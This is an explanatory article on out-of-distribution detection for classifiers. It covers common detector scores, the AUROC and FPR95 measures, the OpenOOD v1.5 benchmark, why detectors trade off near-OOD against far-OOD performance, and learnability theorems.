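# Trade-offs in out-of-distribution detection: hard test sets, other test sets and classification accuracy

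## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the kind of data the model learned from. A trained classifier returns an answer for any input, so a detector works alongside it and flags inputs whose answers are likely to be unreliable. A person can then check them, or the system can fall back on something more cautious. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though similar methods work on text and speech.

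A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, from airplane to truck, has no output for an apple. If it is shown one, it spreads its probability over the ten classes, and the largest share, which is its confidence, may be very large. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They worried that a doctor would have no reason to recheck a wrong diagnosis that a model made with high confidence. However, when they compared real digits with noise images, the digit received the higher confidence in about 90% of pairs. The confidence was useless as a probability but still quite good for ranking inputs, which is all a detector needs.

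### Two kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same kind of source as the training set and show the same classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, which in most benchmarks means that they show a class the model never learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines two kinds of shift. Semantic shift means that the test labels do not overlap with the training labels. Covariate shift means that the distribution of images, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same, as when a photo of a dog is blurred but its correct label is still "dog".

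*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned bicycles, and a familiar object seen at night is a covariate shift. Many test images show a large shift of both kinds. For example, a cropped house number shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier has a new label and looks very different from the training photographs.

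Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the night-time image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* makes a case for flagging covariate shift too, because the classifier will probably do worse on such images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the field's main benchmark, counts them as ID because their labels are still known, and it adds a "full-spectrum" test in which a good detector accepts them.

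Near-OOD (hard) test sets closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD (easy) sets hardly resemble them at all. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

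### The score and the threshold

A detector consists of a score S(x), which is higher for more familiar inputs, and a threshold λ. It accepts x as in-distribution (ID) when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Practitioners usually set λ using ID data alone, at the value that accepts 95% of it, so the detector flags about one ID input in twenty however good the score is. A better score flags more outliers at the same ID acceptance rate.

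Four scores are common in the literature. The logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) are the classifier's raw outputs for its K classes. The features φ(x) are the activations of the layer just before the logits. The backbone is the trained network that produces both.

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the score is the largest one:

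MSP(x) = maxⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the negative of a quantity they call energy, where T is a temperature constant, normally 1:

−E(x) = T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

At T = 1, the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. MSP therefore depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Suppose one input to a three-class model produces logits of 11, 3 and 3, and another produces 7, −1 and −1. The gaps are identical, so both have an MSP of 0.9993, but their energy scores are about 11 and 7. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair from a real CIFAR-10 network, in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

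The other two scores ignore the logits and measure distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μⱼ of every training class and one covariance matrix C that all the classes share. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

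M(x) = maxⱼ −(φ(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μⱼ)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ rescales the space so that a deviation counts for less along directions in which training features vary more. The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues also describe a fuller version that perturbs the input slightly and combines scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, these additions raised AUROC (defined below) from 93.92% to 99.14%, though setting the layer weights requires a regression on validation samples.

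Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption and found that the features of each class failed a standard normality test. Their own score assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, z(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and looks up the k-th closest training example z₍ₖ₎:

−rₖ(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. The drawback is that the detector has to store a feature vector for every training image.

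All four are post-hoc detectors, which can be computed on a trained classifier without changing its weights. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, group the many successors by what they use. Some need only the classifier's outputs, some need features and class labels, some need both features and outputs, and others need a stored bank of training features or a tuned constant that reshapes the activations.

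Other methods change how the network is trained. Some use only ID data. LogitNorm, for instance, trains the network on logit vectors of normalised length, and RotPred gives the network a second task, predicting the angle by which an image has been rotated. Others add sample outliers to the training data. Outlier exposure, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), trains the classifier to be uncertain on these outliers.

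ID accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, all twenty post-hoc detectors have the same ID accuracy, 95.06%, because they use the same networks. LogitNorm and RotPred, which change how the network is trained, have 94.30% and 95.35%. These figures count every ID test image, including those that the detector would have flagged, so users can still lose correct answers when a post-hoc detector leaves ID accuracy unchanged.

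### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more foreign than a random ID input. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose detector A, which gives higher scores to images that look more ID, scores four ID images 9, 8, 7 and 3, and four OOD images 6, 4, 2 and 1. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images with 9, 8 and 7 each score higher than all four OOD images, which gives 12 correct pairs. The ID image with 3 scores higher than only the OOD images with 2 and 1, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%.

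FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold drops to 3. The system then accepts the outliers that score 6 and 4, and FPR95 is 50%.

The two measures can rank a pair of detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detector B scores the ID images 8, 7, 6 and 5 and the outliers 9, 4, 2 and 1. Each ID image scores higher than only three of the four outliers, so AUROC falls to 12/16, or 75%. But a threshold of 5 accepts all the ID images and just one outlier, so FPR95 improves to 25%. This also happens with real detectors. On a test set of texture photographs, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, Liu and colleagues found that switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

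The meaning of FPR95 varies between papers because they differ on which class counts as positive. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the first OpenOOD paper treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Lee and colleagues also treat ID as positive, but they report the share of OOD inputs detected, which is 100% minus FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues and OpenOOD v1.5 treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold detects 95% of OOD inputs.

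Switching the positive class reverses the ranking of the two detectors on the toy scores. To catch all four outliers, detector A needs a threshold just above 6 and wrongly flags one ID image in four. Detector B needs a threshold above 9 and flags every ID image. B's FPR95 is therefore lower than A's under one convention (25% against 50%) and higher under the other (100% against 25%). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two versions without explanation. Taking ID as positive is more common among the papers that introduced the four scores, and FPR95 without further comment means that version. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC figures, unlike FPR95 figures, are comparable across the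 two conventions.

Neither measure depends on how rare outliers are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which ten are outliers, and runs at the usual threshold with an FPR95 of 50%. It catches five of the outliers but also flags about 500 ordinary inputs. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of outliers.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

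For years, researchers chose their own outliers for testing, and some tuned their detectors on the same outliers they used to report results. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to fix both problems. It has four standard benchmarks, each named after its in-distribution dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets for CIFAR and ImageNet.

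| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |
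| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. Tiny ImageNet consists of small photographs of objects, MNIST of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers and Places365 of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR classes, because a detector is correct to accept an image of a CIFAR class, such as a truck, even if it comes from another dataset.

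The CIFAR benchmarks separate near from far test sets by content, with object photographs as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. This doesn't work well for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes are so diverse that almost any image resembles one of them. The ImageNet datasets were therefore grouped by how well existing detectors did on them, and the difficult ones were called near. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes the finding that detectors do worse on near sets partly circular. MSP reaches 76.02% AUROC on the near sets of ImageNet-1K and 85.23% on the far sets, but the grouping itself favors such a gap. Near sets are usually harder on other benchmarks too, but on CIFAR-100, where the grouping was by content, MSP does slightly better on the near sets (80.27%) than on the far ones (77.76%).

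The main scores are averages over the datasets in each group. SSB-hard and NINCO count equally despite their different sizes, and a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

Many detectors have a constant to set, such as the k in nearest-neighbour distance. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate validation outliers for this, and Lee and Kang describe choosing constants on that split as current practice. The validation and test classes do not overlap, but the validation images come from a collection that also supplies one of the test sets: Tiny ImageNet (near-OOD) for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O (far-OOD) for ImageNet.

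### The four quantities

A change to a detector or its backbone can affect detection on the hard sets, detection on the other sets, ID accuracy, and accuracy under covariate shift. The first two can move in opposite directions even when the network stays fixed. On ImageNet-1K, switching from MSP to nearest-neighbour distance lowers near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 71.10% and raises far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 90.18%. ID accuracy can change once the weights are retrained. Accuracy under covariate shift is the share of altered pictures of known classes, such as blurred or redrawn ones, that the system still labels correctly. In practice it also depends on the detector, because a user who discards flagged inputs also discards any that were labelled correctly.

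## Why does a score that wins on one test set lose on another?

If a researcher knew the exact distribution of the outliers, one score would be at least as good as every other:

r(x) = p(x given OOD) / p(x given ID)

The numerator is the density of x among the outliers, and the denominator is its density among ordinary inputs. A large r(x) therefore indicates an outlier, unlike S(x), which is higher for familiar inputs. To see why the ratio is best, suppose that a system may wrongly flag 5% of its ordinary inputs. It catches the most outliers by flagging the inputs with the highest ratios, because these include the most outliers per false alarm. Neyman and Pearson proved this for statistical tests in 1933. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a detector using the ratio catches the most outliers at every rate of false alarms, so no score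 can have a better AUROC or FPR95.

Training data provide some information about p(x given ID), but the numerator, p(x given OOD), changes with the test set. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace this point to Bishop, who in 1994 described novelty detection as a choice between two distributions. Someone who designs a detector from ID data alone has to guess the OOD distribution, and a guess that suits one set of outliers may be badly wrong for another.

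### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose that every input is a single number and that ID inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One test set has outliers from N(2,1), to the right of the ID data, and another has outliers from N(−2,1), to the left. The ratio of outlier density to ID density is exp(2x − 2) for the right-hand outliers and exp(−2x − 2) for the left-hand ones. Compared with its frequency among ID inputs, an input of 3 is about 55 times as common among right-hand outliers but about 3,000 times rarer among left-hand outliers.

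AUROC depends only on how a score orders the inputs, and exp(2x − 2) rises with x, so x itself is an ideal score for the right-hand outliers. For a random outlier a and a random ID input b, the difference a − b is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the AUROC is

P(a > b) = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the left-hand outliers the difference has mean −2, and the AUROC of the same score is Φ(−1.414) = 0.079. The best possible score for one test set is the worst possible score for the other.

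A more cautious designer might use |x|, the distance from the middle of the ID data. An outlier beats an ID input on this score when a² > b², or equivalently when (a − b)(a + b) > 0. For right-hand outliers, a − b and a + b are both normal with mean 2 and variance 2. They are also independent, because they are jointly normal and their covariance is Var(a) − Var(b) = 0. The product is positive if both are positive or both are negative:

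0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855

By symmetry, |x| also has an AUROC of 0.855 on the left-hand outliers. The FPR95 of x is 36% on right-hand outliers and nearly 100% on left-hand ones, while that of |x| is 48% on each.

No score can do better than |x| on both sets at once. The average of a score's two AUROCs equals its AUROC on an equal mixture of the two kinds of outlier. The ideal ratio for that mixture is the average of exp(2x − 2) and exp(−2x − 2), which rises with |x|, so |x| has the highest possible average, 0.855. A score that gets 0.921 on one set can therefore get at most 0.789 on the other.

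Scores between the two extremes show how much detection on one test set is lost for a gain on the other. For example, measuring distance from a point slightly to the left of zero favours outliers on the right. The same calculation as for |x| applies, except that one factor has a shifted mean.

| Score (higher = more foreign) | AUROC, outliers at 2 | AUROC, outliers at −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
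| Distance from 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Distance from −0.5 | 0.907 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| Distance from −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.710 |
| x | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

Moving the reference point from 0 to −0.5 gains 5.2 points on the right but loses 13.6 on the left. Moving it another half unit, to −1, gains a further 1.2 points on the right and loses a further 21.9 on the left.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the right-hand case to show that a worse model of the ID data can be better at detecting these outliers. If a researcher models the ID data as N(μ,1) and flags inputs of low density, the correct model has μ = 0, but detection improves as μ moves towards minus infinity. They found something similar in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score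 with the identity matrix, the fit to the ID features got worse, but AUROC on the ImageNet-OOD test set rose at every step.

### Which outliers does each score suit?

The compromise score |x| also fails on some outliers. Zhang and Wischik consider outliers from N(0,ε²) with a small ε, which cluster around zero, where the ID density is highest. With ε = 0.1, the AUROC of |x| is (2/π)·arctan(0.1), or about 0.06. Low density is a reasonable sign that an input is unusual, but inputs from another distribution can still fall where the ID density is high. Zhang and Wischik argue that this explains why a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images, which had puzzled researchers. The house numbers have roughly the same mean as the CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance, so they lie inside the ID data, much as the outliers near zero do.

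Density and distance scores use only the denominator of the ratio, the ID density. That is enough if the numerator is constant, meaning the outliers are spread evenly over the whole space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking by ID density alone gives the best possible AUROC in that case, and uses this to defend density methods. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on text, uses the same fact to criticise most distance-based detectors, on the grounds that they amount to estimates of ID density and so rely on an even spread of outliers that real data may not have.

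Evenness also depends on how the inputs are represented. Stretching one axis changes every density along it but leaves the ratio of two densities unchanged. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a density model tracks individual breeds, any dog will look about 100 times more foreign than any cat, even though both are ID. A model that tracked only the two species would not have this bias.

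Zhang and Wischik work out which outliers would make a score based on class probabilities optimal. They use entropy, which is closely related to MSP and measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Flagging inputs with high entropy is optimal when the density of outliers is proportional to exp(H(x)) · p(x given ID), where H(x) is the entropy. Such outliers look like ordinary inputs but are more ambiguous. This may describe some near-OOD images fairly well, but it seems a poor description of handwritten digits shown to a network trained to classify animals and vehicles.

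One could also try to learn the ratio directly. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal binary classifier, trained to separate ID data from sample outliers, ranks inputs exactly as the ratio for those outliers does. This ranking is guaranteed to be optimal only if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the sample outliers. How well such training works on other outliers is an empirical question.

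### MSP and distance change places

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small two-dimensional datasets. MSP from a linear classifier does better on one, and a score based on distance to the nearest training point does better on the other. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly.

In one dataset, the two ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A boundary midway between the classes is 5.7 units from each class centre and 17.7 units from the centre of the outliers. A linear classifier becomes more confident as a point moves away from its boundary, so it is more confident about every outlier than about any ID point, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. The outliers are about 12 units from the nearest class, so the distance score has an AUROC of 100%.

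In the other dataset, most ID points lie on two rings, centred at (−5, −5) and (8, 8), each with a radius of 2.5. Six stray points of one class sit near (−0.8, −0.8), and the outliers cluster around the origin. The outliers are closer to the decision boundary than any ID point, and MSP reaches 100%. The distance score falls to 32.5% because the outliers are about 1.1 units from the stray points. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.0 or 1.7 units apart, and half of the ID points are in the test set, so many ID test points are farther from the training data than the outliers are.

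Small changes to the distance score also matter. On the ring dataset, Tajwar and colleagues averaged the squared distance to all training points in each class, then took the closest class. AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100% because the few stray points no longer dominated. Also averaging over the two classes gave 0%, because the outliers lie between the rings. With a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, averaging over the classes instead of taking the closest one lowered AUROC from 76.2% to 44.1% on house numbers but raised it from 77.4% to 82.7% on photographs of scenes.

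They then compared methods on 16 pairs of real ID and OOD datasets, using three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and one network design, without tuning anything on outliers. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs. It beat ODIN, a variant of MSP that softens the probabilities before taking the largest, on 12. This ranking is more consistent than the paper's title suggests. However, six of the 14 wins over MSP were on networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and were by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Both losses to MSP were on networks trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of objects as the outliers.

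The order changed when they cut the ID training set to a tenth of its size. Mahalanobis distance then beat MSP on only 7 pairs and ODIN on only 3. They put this down to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. Four of the pairs show how uneven the effect was (AUROC, %):

| ID dataset | Outliers | MSP, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | MSP, 10% of data | Mahalanobis, 10% of data |
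|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 82.3 |

With a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 29 points on house numbers but loses to it by 5 on CIFAR-100, so researchers who each used only one of these test sets would disagree about which score is better. With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on both test sets, and by more on CIFAR-100. The toy datasets prove that a score can gain on one test set and lose on another, and the real pairs suggest that this happens often enough to matter, but not that better far-OOD detection always comes with worse near-OOD detection.

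### What the features contain

The detector usually works on a network's features, and training may have removed the information that would identify an outlier. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, close to chance. Training had only required the network to tell cats from vehicles, and the differences between cats and dogs don't help with that.

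To measure how much of the error has this cause, they took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each OOD dataset they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike an ordinary detector, is trained on both ID and OOD features, and tested it on held-out examples of both. They treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as irreducible, because the features of those inputs look the same. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses.

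Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features. A network may have hundreds of feature directions, but only a few separate ID inputs from a given kind of outlier, and the rest add noise to the distance. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to ID and OOD features together. They then kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC on the OOD dataset. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

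With features from a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. The one-dimensional example showed the same effect, since a reference point that helps detect outliers on the right makes outliers on the left harder to detect. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant meant to discount uninformative directions using ID data alone, brought little or no benefit for the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

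Combining a feature score with a logit score might help if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tried adding normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, and also tested ViM, a published hybrid. The combinations helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If an outlier has the same features as an ID image, it also has the same logits, because the network computes the logits from the features.

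*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap on documents and text as well as images. Balachandran recorded how a network's internal representation of an input shifts when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear reader trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs on these measurements with AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. The gap varied a lot. With memos as the held-out class in a collection of scanned documents, Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features reached 93.7% and the reader 98.5%. With a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware held out, the ID-only detectors scored between 51% and 60%, and the reader 88.2%. In the newsgroup case, most of the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs was present, but the detectors had no way to identify which part of it was relevant.

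### Uncertainty about the label is not novelty

Logit scores also do poorly at separating ambiguous images from outliers. The ideal ratio depends only on the densities of inputs, while MSP depends on how the classifier divides probability among its labels. An ordinary photograph of a desk with a laptop on it may have two correct labels, so a good classifier should split probability between them, which lowers MSP. Li and colleagues compared the ImageNet images to which human annotators had given several labels with the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. The logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

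The opposite mistake, accepting an outlier as ID, is also common. On the "striped" class of Textures, the networks were as confident as on ID images, and every logit score did about as well as chance. MSP accepted 66.5% of outliers at the usual threshold, on average over 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

They found the same weakness in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, four logit scores had FPR95 values between 95.0% and 95.7%, which is what random guessing would give. On QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles, the values were between 82.6% and 88.4%. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. That makes it a covariate shift, and under the full-spectrum rule a detector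 should accept those inputs.

Better uncertainty estimates would not remove the confusion. Many researchers separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data, from noise in the labels, and hope that it will reveal outliers. But epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, while outliers remain just as different from those data. A method can also be good at finding a classifier's avoidable errors and still be poor at detecting outliers. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 test images that each had about fifty human labels. They used the labels to estimate how much worse the classifier did on each image than the best possible predictor. They then ranked the methods by how well they located this avoidable error and by how well they detected outliers. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for near-OOD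 and 0.04 for far-OOD. With two other measures of error, the correlations were higher, between 0.22 and 0.53.

### When can a detector learn to handle every kind of outlier?

The examples so far leave open whether a cleverer algorithm, or much more ID data, would remove the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat this as a question in learning theory. They call a pair of one ID distribution and one OOD distribution a domain, and a set of domains that an algorithm must be ready for a domain space. The algorithm sees n labelled ID examples and no outliers. Detection is learnable under AUROC if some algorithm A satisfies

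E[ supᵣ AUROC(r; D) − AUROC(A(S); D) ] ≤ ε(n) for every domain D in the space

Here S is the training sample and A(S) is the ranking the algorithm produces from it. The term supᵣ AUROC(r; D) is the best AUROC that any available ranking r can achieve on domain D, and the bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. Because the condition must hold for every domain, the same algorithm has to approach the best result for each kind of outlier, at a rate fixed in advance, without knowing which kind it will meet.

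The one-dimensional example already fails this test when the domain space has just two members, N(0,1) paired with N(2,1) and N(0,1) paired with N(−2,1). The training samples look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which outliers to expect. The best AUROC on each domain is 0.921, but no ranking averages more than 0.855 over the two. The algorithm therefore falls short by at least 0.066 on at least one domain, however many ID examples it has. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection is learnable only if the best AUROC on a mixture of two outlier distributions equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each alone. In this example, the best AUROC on the mixture is 0.855 and the weighted average is 0.921.

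They also define learnability under risk, the expected loss when the system must either name the correct class or flag the input. Under this definition, the algorithm can fail even with a single, fully known outlier distribution if that distribution overlaps with the ID data. With outliers from N(2,1) and both kinds of error weighted equally, the best threshold is x = 1 when half of all inputs are outliers and about x = 2.1 when a tenth are. The algorithm can't infer that share from ID examples.

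The impossibility theorems cover two large domain spaces. One is the total space, which contains every possible domain. In that space, detection is not learnable under risk if any two of the available classifiers flag different inputs. It is also not learnable under AUROC if any two of the available rankings put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

The separate space contains only domains whose ID and OOD distributions never produce the same input, so a perfect detector exists for every domain. Even so, detection may not be learnable there for classifiers of limited capacity. Learning theorists measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification. For detection in the separate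 space, Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension rules out learning under risk if each input can be flagged by at least one classifier in the family and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept. Under AUROC, a finite VC dimension rules out learning if the space of inputs is large enough relative to that dimension.

One positive result is that, in the separate space, sufficiently large neural networks can learn detection if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. A CIFAR image, for example, has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. But the network may have to represent almost every way of dividing these images into accepted and flagged ones, so the guarantee has no practical use.

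Other conditions are closer to real use. With finitely many ID distributions and bounded inputs, detection is learnable under risk exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single classifier can come close to the best possible performance on the ID data and on every permitted kind of outlier at the same time. This compatibility condition rules out a trade-off between them. Detection is also learnable when the densities stay within fixed bounds, a perfect detector exists and the classifiers have limited capacity. A third case is far-OOD data in a strict sense, where every outlier lies at least τ away from every ID input and the input space is bounded and closed. The nearest-neighbour detector then converges to the right answer. Near-OOD sets may overlap with the ID data, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question.

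### A follow-up with a looser definition

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They separate uniform learnability, in which one sample size must suffice for every domain, from non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm may keep drawing ID examples for as long as the particular domain requires. Their main results, for inputs in ordinary n-dimensional space, are these:

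| What is assumed about the data | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
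| No overlap, a convex ID region, and ID data with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Looser rules do not make detection learnable when the only assumption is that outliers and ordinary inputs do not overlap. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many domains, and an algorithm that guards against all of them must reject too many ordinary inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) on every domain. With 10% outliers the bound is 9%, while a system that never flags anything has an error of 10%. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists and the family of classifiers is simple enough for ordinary learning. The counterexample uses a family with a VC dimension of 1, in which each classifier accepts every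 number between 0 and 1 except one.

For the case with a gap, the algorithm is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1, which accepts an input if some training example lies within τ of it. No outlier lies that close to the ID data, so the algorithm never accepts one, and with enough training examples it accepts nearly all ID inputs. The result for smooth densities is more interesting for near-OOD detection because it needs no gap. A smooth density cannot jump, so little probability mass can lie right next to the border between ID and OOD inputs, and mistakes there add little to the algorithm's total error.

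Both results require constants that practitioners don't know, such as τ or a bound on how fast the density changes. They also apply to whatever space the detector works in. Photographs of cats and dogs do not overlap as images, but they overlapped almost completely in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

### From theorems to benchmarks, and the case for pretraining

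The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all outliers and is based on ID data alone. They concern the worst case over enormous families of outliers, most of which look like nothing a camera would produce, whereas a benchmark contains a handful of datasets. The proofs can't be used to predict which score will win on Textures, or by how much, and they allow one detector to have the highest AUROC on every test set in a benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties and because benchmarks test something closer to an average case. The comparison by Paplhám and colleagues provides some support for this, since near-OOD and far-OOD tests on CIFAR-10 ranked the 14 uncertainty methods in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

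Broad pretraining is the most promising reply to the pessimists. A network trained on a wide variety of images is more likely to have learned to tell dogs from cats, even if its final task doesn't require it, so more kinds of outlier should end up away from the ID features. Li and colleagues accept that this generally works, and their figures support it. With MSP, moving from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, lowered FPR95 from 77.4% to 56.2% on ImageNet-OOD, from 66.2% to 48.0% on Textures and from 70.3% to 44.8% on iNaturalist. Selecting directions within a fixed set of features, by contrast, had helped one dataset at the expense of the others.

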